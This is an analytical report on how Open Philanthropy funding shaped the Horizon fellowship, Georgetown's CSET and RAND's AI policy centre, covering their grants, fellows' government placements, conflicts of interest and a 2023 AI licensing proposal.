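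Fifteen placements in Congress would be less than a fifth of the fellows Horizon had placed by January 2026. The party split is good evidence that Horizon's fellows are acceptable to both parties, but readers can infer little from it about the fellows' views on AI risk, which do not divide neatly by party. A Republican office worried about China and a Democratic office worried about corporate power could each want a fellow who favours controls on advanced AI.

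Horizon reports high rates of placement and retention, but its wording has changed over time.

| When and who | Found a placement | After the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, Open Philanthropy | All 15 finalists | Too early |
| Probably 2024, Founders Pledge | 100% | 100% stayed in policy and public service |
| Mid-2025, Horizon | 100% | 100% in policy, public service or graduate study |
| January 2026, Horizon | 100% | "A large majority" stay in policy and public service |
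| July 2026, Horizon | "Nearly 100%" | "Over 90%" moved to full-time policy or government roles |

The drop from 100 percent to "over 90%" may reflect a real change, since more fellows have now finished and federal agencies cut many staff in 2025. Part of the drop may also come from a change in definition. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's mid-2025 call counted alumni who went to graduate school, but the July 2026 figure covers only full-time policy and government work, so the earlier rate might also have been below 100 percent under the newer definition.

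None of these figures gives the share of alumni who work in government. "Policy" roles include jobs at think tanks and advocacy groups, so a fellow who never leaves think tanks counts as a success. The figures also don't measure how much difference the fellowship made. Horizon selects people who already want policy careers, and some would have found one anyway. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge still judged it too early to assess the effect on careers with confidence. A stronger test would track how many applicants who narrowly missed selection reached government without Horizon's help.

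### Whether the programme selects for belief

The August 2022 call lists three selection criteria besides seniority, the first of which is "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". The 2021 version referred more bluntly to alignment with the foundation's "longtermist interests and priorities". When someone asked in the 2021 question session how the fellowship differed from TechCongress and AAAS, the organisers said they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared the foundation's focus on the long-term implications of AI and biosecurity.

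The same documents welcome diversity mainly in other respects. They encourage applications from women, people of colour and others with backgrounds uncommon in technology policy, and call for people who can work with those they disagree with. Horizon itself has since claimed a broader diversity. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that it looks for a variety of perspectives, and in 2025 Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum". It says it does not screen for ideological alignment.

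These statements can all be true if they refer to different years. Open Philanthropy's calls for the 2022 and 2023 cohorts listed sharing its priorities as a criterion. The 2027 call omits that criterion and instead lists knowledge of the applicant's chosen technology. Sharing a foundation's priorities is also a looser test than sharing its beliefs, because a person can think AI policy important without expecting a catastrophe. Still, the wording about longtermism and global risks went beyond an interest in the subject, so the first two rounds seem to have favoured people with something like a safety-aligned outlook. Horizon's denial is credible for later rounds but hard to check from outside, because that would require its scoring guides and the applications it rejected.

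Horizon could also end up with many safety-aligned fellows without screening for belief, simply because many applicants are already safety-aligned. Suppose that half of the applicants think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that selectors don't know this and choose on ability alone. If ability is unrelated to the belief, about half of the fellows will hold it, which may be a far larger share than among ordinary congressional staff.

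The applicant pool probably leans toward people worried about AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy posted its first two calls on the Effective Altruism Forum. The call for the 2025 cohort, *Applications are now open for the 2025 Horizon Fellowship cohort*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI catastrophe. An effective altruist opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". Horizon prefers applicants with demonstrated expertise, which can include "deep self-study". This may add to the lean, since fear of catastrophe is one reason people study AI in their spare time, though commercial interest and enthusiasm for the technology are others. Horizon also recruits in more ordinary places, and career offices at Binghamton and Rutgers University both advertised the 2027 fellowship to their students.

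Host offices provide a second filter, which can work against the first. A fellow whose views put off a senator's staff will not get the placement, while an office that already worries about AI may seek out someone who agrees with it. There is little direct evidence about fellows' opinions. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and the Examiner notes that some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The essays are better evidence because anyone can read them. They show that fellows do not all think alike, but not how common safety-aligned views are among the more than 100 fellows.

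### How it compares with TechCongress and GovAI

Open Philanthropy modelled its fellowship partly on TechCongress, and the organisers expected participants to find the two much alike. Each trains its fellows, helps them find an office and pays them while the office directs their work. TechCongress is older and has placed more people, but only in Congress, while Horizon also places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks. The think tank track gives recent graduates a way into the programme and lets fellows build a record in policy research before they try for a government job. Because of this track, many people described as Horizon fellows have never worked in government.

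GovAI, which researches AI governance, runs a programme in Washington that is shorter than Horizon's. Its fellows spent June to August 2026 on research projects with expert supervisors, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). They improve their skills and meet people in the field, but the programme does not place them in a government office. A GovAI fellow may influence policy through a paper that an official reads or by taking a government job later, while a Horizon fellow in an agency can draft its memos.

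### Horizon since the 2025 change of administration

Horizon had reason to expect trouble when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, because its first funder had ties to effective altruism and Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) had made its fellows a target for critics of that funding. Cuts to the federal workforce that year also left fewer permanent jobs for fellows to move into.

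The fellowship still grew, and its 2026 cohort of 35 is more than twice the size of the first. Horizon said in January 2026 that the main obstacle to growing further was a shortage of its own staff. Its hosts now include right-leaning institutions such as the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, as well as the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Horizon also had Republican connections before the election. Cause IQ listed Michael Kratsios, who became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025, as a board member. Horizon's tax filing for 2024 does not list him as a director, so Cause IQ may be referring to Horizon's bipartisan advisory board.

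Horizon has also added faster and larger programmes. In 2026 it advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible. The Career Accelerator, which began in 2025, provides part-time remote training, mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 per participant for career development, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Its first two cohorts had more than 60 participants and received about $400,000 in grants. Horizon planned to expand it to between 100 and 150 people a year, with at least $1 million in annual grants. Participants may go on to internships, graduate school or ordinary government jobs, where they would have no fellowship title showing that Horizon had helped them.

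## How Georgetown's CSET became a source of officials

Open Philanthropy put far more money into CSET, the Georgetown think tank it helped launch in 2019, than into Horizon, which supports people while they work in government. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and at least three of its researchers later worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House.

### The 2019 grant

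Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years, which Georgetown University said would create the country's largest centre for AI and policy. The foundation gave its reasons on its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to face growing demands to act if AI research kept advancing quickly. Their decisions on funding and regulation could do great good or harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019, so the foundation wanted officials to have good advice available.

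Open Philanthropy also worried that national security officials often care too much about technological superiority, as Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, had argued in his report *Technology Roulette*. A country with better technology than its rivals can still suffer accidents, as well as what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any one part of it. His example was the First World War. Open Philanthropy feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority in AI would make such dangers worse, for instance by feeding an arms race.

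CSET's main goals were to assess technology in other countries, give officials reports and briefings with practical options, and prepare its staff and students for "key roles within the policy community". Moving people into influential jobs was thus an open purpose from the beginning. But the "policy community" could include think tanks as well as government, and the goals did not include any particular policy for them to pursue.

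Open Philanthropy also published its doubts. It thought the risks of advanced AI were still speculative, so it might be too early to give useful advice. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and security and so bring on regulation too soon, which could do harm. This passage is evidence against the suspicion that the foundation created CSET to hasten regulation. But CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, so it is a public statement that suited both sides, not a candid internal memo.

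Another doubt was that Matheny might leave, in which case the foundation would have to reconsider its support. It had checked his reputation in private conversations with defence and intelligence leaders. It also believed, citing his years of work in global health, that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Matheny joined the White House in early 2021, and that August the foundation awarded CSET another large grant under a new director, Dewey Murdick. Matheny's departure was a loss to the centre, but it also served the goal of preparing people for policy roles.

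### What Open Philanthropy gave, and who else paid

Open Philanthropy made at least four grants to CSET.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launching the centre, over five years |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years |
| 2021 or later | $3,330,000 | A biosecurity project, over three years |
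| Total | $105,250,000 | |

The first 2021 grant was meant to add to Open Philanthropy's original support, particularly for work on AI and security. The second appears in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The biosecurity money came from a different Open Philanthropy programme and paid for a study of biological research that could also be misused.

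The Washington Examiner gives a lower total of $97 million for 2019 to 2021, probably because it omits the $8 million grant. In August 2021 CSET announced that its main funder had added $42 million to its original $55 million grant, which makes $97 million. The $42 million is also close to the sum of the August grant and the biosecurity grant. CSET put its total funding at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, so these figures describe money promised over several years, not money received by the end of 2021.

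Other donors gave much less. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for CyberAI, the project that Ben Buchanan later directed. The foundation gave CSET another $300,000 in 2023 and $275,000 in 2024. The Musk Foundation and the NobleReach Foundation had each given at least $1 million by the end of 2023, according to the donor list in CSET (2023), the centre's annual report. The list groups donors into ranges, but even if every other donor gave the maximum in its range, Open Philanthropy supplied more than four-fifths of the money.

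Murdick said in 2021 that this kind of support let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects, a freedom many think tanks lack. But CSET also depended heavily on one foundation to renew its funding, and by 2023 Murdick was promising to diversify.

### Reports, briefings and hiring

CSET had 63 full-time staff in 2023. That year it published more than 50 reports, gave over 300 briefings and testified eight times. It collects more of its own data than most think tanks do. CSET's *Who We Are* lists nearly 60 datasets, which data scientists build and analysts use to answer policy questions. The centre also translates foreign documents, most of them Chinese. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 and published 192, including China's five-year plan, and it offers translations to others on request. This gives officials who can't read Chinese a practical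 reason to deal with CSET, whatever they think of its donors.

A recent project shows how the method brings CSET into contact with policymakers. CSET researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military to find out which companies were supplying it. The Wall Street Journal published the findings as an exclusive in 2025. CSET then held a conference on them, with John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, as the main speaker. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the research also informed congressional oversight of chip exports.

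The centre's claims of influence deserve some caution, since it makes them in documents that also thank donors. For example, a 2023 report by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies. CSET says President Biden's later order on outbound investment reflected some of the policies the report recommended. But the report appeared at the height of a debate about such investment, so the White House could easily have got the same ideas elsewhere. The influence of CSET's early work on semiconductors is similarly hard to trace, on a larger scale.

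CSET recruited its first staff mainly from the security field. Open Philanthropy's grant page describes seven members of the founding team besides Matheny, and four of them had held national security posts. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source branch. Murdick had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and at the intelligence agencies' research organisation, which Matheny had directed. The other two of the four were Jamie Baker, a former judge who had served on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, and Michael Sulmeyer, who had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon.

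Only one of the seven, Helen Toner, came from Open Philanthropy. She had advised policymakers and grantmakers there, then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI, which was at Oxford at the time. Zwetsloot of Horizon had also worked at CSET. These connections brought the centre close to effective altruism, but they are poor evidence of what Hannas or Baker thought about AI catastrophe.

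### AI catastrophe or competition with China

Judging by CSET's own accounts of its work, it has paid more attention to competition with China than to catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023 it had five lines of research. One examined how AI systems fail and how to test and regulate them, but it dealt with harms AI was already causing as well as more distant dangers. The other four covered government use of AI, American competitiveness, the workforce, and the technology programmes of countries such as China.

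CSET's grants programme for outside researchers is its work closest to Open Philanthropy's original concerns. The programme has funded technical research on keeping increasingly general AI systems in line with their designers' intentions and on letting outsiders inspect private models. CSET has also held workshops on the risks of the most advanced models, including one with Google DeepMind in 2023. In 2025 it hosted a workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, a possibility that features in many arguments about loss of control.

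Much of CSET's other work could have come from a centre with no interest in catastrophic risk. The two congressional testimonies among its highlights for 2025 both concerned protecting American technology from China, and that year's spring symposium was titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. In CSET's *Partnerships, Leadership in Linchpin Technologies Are Key to Maintaining the U.S. Edge*, the researcher Saif Khan urges senators to focus on leadership in semiconductors and AI. *Outpaced*, which CSET published in August 2026, recommends ways to get American technology to the armed forces faster and more securely.

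This emphasis is in tension with the foundation's warning about superiority. One reasonable defence is that assessing foreign technology was among the goals from the start, and that security officials are more likely to listen to warnings about accidents from people who also help them with China. It is equally possible that CSET simply followed its audience's interests, as think tanks often do. Either way, a reader who knew only the publications would probably take CSET for a technology and national security centre that does some AI safety work on the side.

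Some of its research also challenges ideas common among people who worry about catastrophe. Many of them want governments to regulate access to computing power because they expect more of it to produce more capable and dangerous models. CSET argued that growth in the computing power used for AI was slowing. It then surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that talented people were the main resource. Murdick said he wanted to bring evidence to debates that could "drift toward groupthink", and gave computing power as an example. A centre that merely repeated its funder's outlook would have been unlikely to publish this research, whether or not CSET was right about the trend.

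CSET's analysts take sides on regulation. In 2025, three of them argued in The Hill against a proposed ban on state AI laws, saying it would hurt American innovation and security. Open Philanthropy's worry in 2019 about acting too early evidently did not lead CSET to bar its analysts from supporting regulation.

### The people who moved into government

By August 2021, former CSET staff were working at the NSC, the White House science office (OSTP) and Congress, and some staff still at CSET were on fellowships in the executive branch and Congress. CSET did not name them in its announcement. Public biographies document the careers of the following four people.

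| Person | Role at CSET | Government posts after CSET | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director, 2019–2021 | Deputy assistant to the president for national security, NSC coordinator for technology and OSTP deputy director, all held together from 2021 | Had left in 2022 to lead the research organisation RAND |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | NSC, 2021–2025, including as coordinator for technology and national security | Head of national security policy at Anthropic and visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution |
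| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow, then director of CyberAI | White House, 2021–2025, as an NSC director for technology and national security and then special adviser on AI | Professor at Johns Hopkins University |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow | NSC director for technology and national security, senior adviser to the House China committee, and counselor to the commerce secretary (dates not given) | Fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank |

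The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024) lists the three posts Matheny held at once and calls him the administration's "go-to guy" on how technology affected national security. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, a speaker biography, gives Chhabra's dates and credits him with leading the development of policy on export controls, among other subjects. People often write or approve their own speaker biographies, so this one is good evidence of his job but weaker evidence of how much he personally changed policy.

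The sources for Buchanan vary in reliability. *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS, confirms his two White House roles. The source for his move to Johns Hopkins is a bookseller's author note, AbeBooks' *Ben Buchanan*. A biography from the Institute for Progress (IFP) lists Khan's posts. A second biography, from ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, shows that he was a visiting professor there while serving at the NSC. This resembles Buchanan's arrangement with Georgetown, but the biography does not show who paid Khan or whether he was on an IPA assignment.

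CSET probably mattered less to some of these careers than to others. Matheny and Chhabra could plausibly have returned to government without it. Matheny had been a senior intelligence official before he joined, and Chhabra had worked at the Pentagon and on the NSC staff. CSET's *Tarun Chhabra* shows that he was also a Brookings fellow during his time at the centre. For both men, CSET was a place to work between government jobs, as Washington think tanks have long been for officials.

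Khan's path more likely depended on CSET. He was a technology lawyer with degrees in physics, and his biographies mention no government post before he joined the centre. Buchanan was already a Georgetown professor with a book on cybersecurity, but Matheny brought him into the White House. New officials know former colleagues whose work they trust. CSET's influence on hiring may have come more from these working relationships than from anything Open Philanthropy did after making the grants.

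Chhabra is the only one of the four whose listed job is at an AI company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He now speaks for the company on the issues he handled in government. In December 2025 he testified on its behalf before a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). USCC's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026), a biography from a commission that advises Congress on China, still listed him at Anthropic in February 2026.

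His move is not unusual for officials of that administration. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of Biden's approach to AI, looked up 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and ten people from a Defense Department office. Most of the leading figures had gone to universities and think tanks, and some had joined the industry. The four CSET alumni fit that pattern, but they are too few to show whether its alumni are more or less likely than their colleagues to join AI companies.

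### CSET since 2025

Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, when Murdick left, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. CSET still called her interim when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, according to its *Helen Toner*. Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*, an undated profile, calls her executive director, so the appointment may since have become permanent. Toner used to work at Open Philanthropy, but her new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe, has a more conventional defence background. LaPointe came from the Navy Department, where she directed strategic assessment, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*.

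Former officials have also taken roles at CSET. In 2025 it set up an advisory board whose six founding members include Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under Biden. BIS writes and enforces export controls.

CSET seems to have kept its access to policymakers after the change of president. Moolenaar's appearance at its conference is one sign of continued Republican interest, and one of its researchers described parts of the Trump administration's AI plan as promising and in line with earlier CSET recommendations. Toner's priorities for 2026 were the American and Chinese technology industries, military and intelligence uses of AI, a project to map scientific research, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. In September 2026 the centre was recruiting someone to lead its research on the national security uses of AI, according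 to CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*. It has shrunk somewhat, from 63 full-time staff in 2023 to the 50-person team Toner mentioned in CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*.

CSET's funding has changed more. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) still listed Open Philanthropy as the only donor in the top group, with Microsoft and Google Research among the smaller donors. The report for 2025 lists only that year's donors, which include neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving. The largest were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

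Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $15 million a year from 2019 to 2025. Unless Falls or Google.org gave many times the $1 million minimum, CSET raised far less than that in 2025, and the earlier grants may still have been funding part of its work. CSET's *Funding Policy* still lists Open Philanthropy, under its old name, as a donor of more than $10 million, but the list seems to include past gifts.

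The newer donors also create conflicts of interest. Apple gave between $15,000 and $100,000 in 2025, and Nvidia, whose chip sales to China depend on rules that CSET studies, gave less than $15,000. CSET requires staff to disclose outside interests that overlap with their work and may remove them from a project. It keeps these disclosures in an internal register, so outsiders cannot easily check how well the policy works.

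## RAND's technology policy work and its philanthropic funding

Jason Matheny left the White House in June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner, and became president of RAND the same year. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation, far older and larger than CSET, his previous think tank, and is funded mainly by government contracts. Under Matheny it built a technology policy centre with help from Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder. The foundation's gifts are small compared with RAND's income, but Matheny could spend them on work that no government client had commissioned.

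### A government contractor that also takes gifts

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. It is best known for its Cold War work on nuclear deterrence and its early contributions to computing. It runs four federally funded research and development centres, which study national and homeland security, and some of its work is classified.

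RAND still gets most of its money from the federal government. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, excluding subcontracts and research that RAND started itself. Federal agencies supplied about $334 million of this, or 71 percent. The federal money included $82.1 million from the Pentagon's central offices and other national security agencies, $72.6 million from the health department and related agencies, and $58.3 million from the Department of Homeland Security. Foundations and other donors gave about 19 percent of total revenue, and companies less than 1 percent.

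RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its research topics. It uses gifts and its endowment for questions that are too new or too urgent to attract a client. RAND did this before Matheny became president. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners* describes an earlier fundraising campaign that included a centre for research on racial equity, which RAND seeded with $1 million from donors and its own resources. Matheny later brought in a large donor whose interest was catastrophic risk.

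### The technology centre

Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny at the National Security Council and the White House science office, also joined RAND in 2022 and became director of its Technology and Security Policy Center. A companion centre, named after the biologist Matthew Meselson, worked on biological threats. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeats Politico's description of Matheny and Alstott as "well-known effective altruists".

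RAND has since built on these two to create a larger body, the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). As RAND describes it, CAST studies how much computing power the most advanced AI needs and how governments could control that power as a policy tool. Other staff study how to protect advanced models, AI's hacking abilities and its demand for electricity. The biological research covers the misuse of AI, the early detection of new pathogens, and "mirror life", possible life forms built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger people, animals and plants. CAST also develops legal and policy options for officials and is trying to build AI analysts to speed up its own research.

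CAST's agenda is much closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns than CSET's is, because several of its research lines deal directly with catastrophe and few of CSET's did. Officials who don't share the funder's fears can still use some of the work, such as research on keeping foreign spies from stealing American companies' models.

CAST also runs Canary, a joint project with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Canary develops tests for dangerous capabilities, for use before a company releases a model. In RAND's *Canary*, Matheny calls the project RAND's first to assess the most advanced systems while companies are still developing them. The money comes mainly from the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put the total at about $38 million, of which METR would receive about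 $17 million. That would leave about $21 million for RAND, more than Open Philanthropy's largest published gift to RAND.

RAND has donors besides Open Philanthropy who worry about AI catastrophe. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center about $1 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. So the centre would not have depended on federal clients alone if Open Philanthropy had stopped giving.

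### Training people as well as producing reports

Matheny used part of Open Philanthropy's first gift to start a technology policy training programme. Good Ventures lists that gift as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. At least three later gifts also funded the programme, so the funder evidently saw it as more than a one-off experiment.

Open Philanthropy's grant pages don't give the curriculum, the number of trainees or the jobs they took afterwards. The pages are good evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted RAND to prepare people for technology policy, but they don't show that the programme moved anyone into government. Horizon publishes far more about its fellows, some of whom have worked at RAND. Horizon may therefore be paying the salary of someone listed as RAND staff, and a graduate of RAND's own programme may never have been a Horizon fellow.

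Two of the gifts also supported RAND's graduate school, which awards doctorates in policy analysis and master's degrees in technology policy and national security. The school has campuses in Santa Monica and Washington, and CAST takes on its students as researchers. Students can therefore gain a degree, research experience and contacts in Washington without a formal fellowship. Similarly, Matheny set aside part of the biosecurity gift to build a "talent pipeline" in that field.

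### What Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy publicly reported at least seven gifts to RAND between April 2023 and May 2025, and let Matheny decide how to spend each one.

| Award date | Amount | What Matheny used it for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Starting the training programme and a research fund |
| May 2023 | $14,000,000 (first reported as $10 million) | Biosecurity research and recruitment into the field |
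| October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Training, the graduate school, a new China research centre and the research fund |
| April 2024 | $2,500,000 | Training and the research fund |
| Probably July 2024 | $5,000,000 | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6,000,000 | The Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2,500,000 | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |
| Total | $46,000,000 | |

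Open Philanthropy seems to have increased the biosecurity gift after first announcing it. Politico reported the amount as $10 million in October 2023, but a later version of Open Philanthropy's grant page lists $14 million. The $5 million gift probably dates from July 2024, since Open Philanthropy refers to its "July 2024 support" on the page for the $6 million gift.

Press and political accounts give smaller totals, each correct for the gifts it covers. Politico's "more than $15 million" combines the first AI gift with the original biosecurity gift. Senator Ted Cruz's "$16 million" combines the two AI gifts of 2023 and leaves out biosecurity. Tax filings provide a rough check on the full list. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* reports $39.3 million from Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, in 2023 and 2024. The gifts announced in those years total $43.5 million, so RAND may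 have received some of the money later.

RAND's fiscal year runs from October to September. In fiscal year 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded RAND about $24 million, and RAND's total revenue was $510.7 million, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. The gifts equaled just under 5 percent of revenue and nearly three-quarters of the $32.7 million that RAND recorded as contributions that year. They had little effect on RAND's solvency but greatly increased the amount of money its president could direct.

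That balance may have changed. Contributions rose to $96.7 million in fiscal year 2025, while Open Philanthropy's one published gift was for $2.5 million. Part of the rise came from Canary, which announced its funding in October 2024, because RAND's accounts include firm promises in the year a donor makes them. RAND's donor list for the year also includes money from the National Philanthropic Trust, given on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name. The list doesn't give the amount, so the foundation may have provided more than its published gifts show.

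### What a discretionary gift permits

A research contract pays RAND to answer a client's question. If the Department of Homeland Security hires RAND to study airport screening, the team can't decide halfway through that AI is more urgent and spend the remaining money on that. A gift that RAND's president can spend at his discretion lets RAND choose the question, hire someone before any client wants the work, and change its plans as the technology changes. It can also pay for things that few clients would buy, such as training people who will leave for jobs elsewhere.

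This freedom is valuable in a field that moves as fast as AI, because agencies often don't know what to ask until someone has done the first study. But it also removes a check, since nobody in government has to agree that the question is worth asking. Much of CAST's research is of this kind. RAND says the centre starts the work independently and donors support it.

Open Philanthropy gave up control over individual projects but still chose whom to trust with the money. It said it made the gifts because Matheny's work at the intelligence agencies' research organisation, at CSET and in the White House had impressed it. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* places the October 2023 gift within its work on potential risks from advanced AI, so the foundation had a fairly clear idea of what the money was for. CSET received five years of support at the start, whereas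 RAND received seven gifts in about two years, so Matheny had reason to consider whether the next one would come, even without instructions from the donor.

RAND's financial records leave some doubt about how freely it could spend the money. RAND lists the Coefficient Giving money under unrestricted gifts and Tallinn's under directed gifts. But it recorded $3.8 million of contributions without donor restrictions in fiscal year 2024, far less than the $24 million that Open Philanthropy awarded, so it must have entered most of the money under another heading or in another year. A gift can count as restricted just because the donor will pay it later, so the accounts don't prove that Open Philanthropy attached conditions. The gift agreements would show whether it did.

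### The licensing proposal of April 2023

On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's permission to develop or release the most capable models. The plan's stated aim was to "constrain the proliferation" of such systems. Alstott wrote that about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" had already received it. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

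Politico obtained the email and described it that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the email's contents. He said Alstott had asked for confidentiality because the document was not yet final, and that Open Philanthropy's money did not affect RAND's recommendations about long-term AI dangers.

Open Philanthropy made its first gift to RAND the same month, which looks bad for RAND but is weak evidence that the gift paid for the plan. By 19 April Alstott had written a detailed proposal and, by his own account, shown it to dozens of people, so he had probably started before RAND could spend much of the money. More plausibly, the foundation supported a team whose members already favoured this sort of policy. That would still matter to a critic, but it is a different charge from buying a recommendation.

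Hiday's explanation for the secrecy is reasonable, since researchers often circulate drafts and don't want strangers to quote them. But it doesn't explain why a plan that was too unfinished for the public was ready for 40 congressional staff. Staff might act on a draft or repeat its arguments to a senator long before a final version appeared, and opponents of licensing couldn't respond because they didn't know the document existed.

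Whether Alstott did anything improper depends partly on whether the work was research, technical assistance or advocacy. Research is meant to answer a question, and at RAND it goes through review before publication. Technical assistance helps officials with a task they have chosen, for instance by explaining how a licensing clause would work or correcting its definitions. Advocacy is meant to persuade officials to adopt a policy. One expert may do all three in a week, and a document can change from one kind of work to another as its author sends it to new people.

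Given how Alstott labeled the plan, it shouldn't be treated as finished RAND research. Sending it to the 40 staffers would be technical assistance if they had asked for options on licensing, but advocacy if he approached them with a policy he wanted Congress to pass, whatever he called it. Politico described the document as a plan "to convince Congress", which points to advocacy, but the phrase is the reporter's and the quoted passages of the email don't show who approached whom. The covering messages to the congressional offices would be the best evidence.

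The distinction matters more at RAND than at an ordinary campaign group because RAND says it does not "advocate for specific policies or political outcomes". RAND can recommend a policy without breaking this promise if the recommendation follows from research that others can inspect. In 2023, Matheny recommended licensing before the House science committee and in the Washington Post, where anyone could quote his statements and argue with them. Alstott's proposal had the authority of a RAND expert but did not receive the public scrutiny that helps justify that authority.

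There is little evidence that the plan changed policy, though if Alstott's figure of 40 is right, it reached an unusually large number of people who could have used it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later included licensing in a proposed framework for AI laws, but they could have gotten the idea from several other sources. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also urged Congress to license advanced AI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, had argued for it too.

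### What RAND's donor rules can prevent

RAND told Politico that it has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". Its published safeguards mostly concern the quality of each study. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes a demanding review process and a commitment to avoid both real and apparent financial conflicts. According to RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, reviewers apply common standards, revised in 2022, at the start of a project, during it and when its results are ready. RAND also publishes the names of its larger funders.

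These rules make it difficult and risky to alter a finding to suit a donor. If a RAND team found that an AI model gave almost no help to someone planning a biological attack, and a donor wanted a more alarming result, the researchers could point to a written rule when they refused, and reviewers could compare the conclusion with the data. The system isn't perfect, because the reviewers are colleagues who work for the same president.

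The rules have much less effect on the choice of study. RAND says it applies the standards from the start of a project, but by then someone has already chosen the question. A reviewer can ask whether a paper on limiting access to AI models is sound, but not why RAND paid for it instead of a paper on biased hiring software. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* carries the usual notice that findings "do not necessarily reflect" the preferences of donors. Even if that is true, a donor who wanted more research on proliferation would still have got it.

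RAND can fairly reply that every funder affects the agenda. The Air Force pays for studies relevant to its own work, and people don't conclude from this that the studies are false. RAND also has more than 380 clients and donors, so it is hard for any one of them to capture the whole organisation. This defence is weaker for the technology centre, because donors support much of its work. A large federal contract on health care elsewhere at RAND doesn't widen the range of AI questions the centre studies.

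Hiday also rejected the complaint that research on catastrophe distracts from the harms AI is causing now, saying that analysts can and should study both. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought that Congress could not attend to both. In his view, it pays attention to a technology issue briefly and then moves on, so the first subject to reach it may crowd out the rest. If he is right, even accurate studies could leave lawmakers with a distorted sense of what matters, and stricter review of RAND's papers would not prevent this.

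Hiring presents a similar problem, because review can't supply the ideas of sceptics the centre never hired, even if it catches unsupported claims by staff who expect a catastrophe. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reports that some people inside RAND accused the organisation of pushing an effective altruist agenda. Their accusation deserves attention because staff can see which proposals their managers turn down. To assess it, an outsider would need to know what those proposals were and whether the managers had good reasons to reject them.

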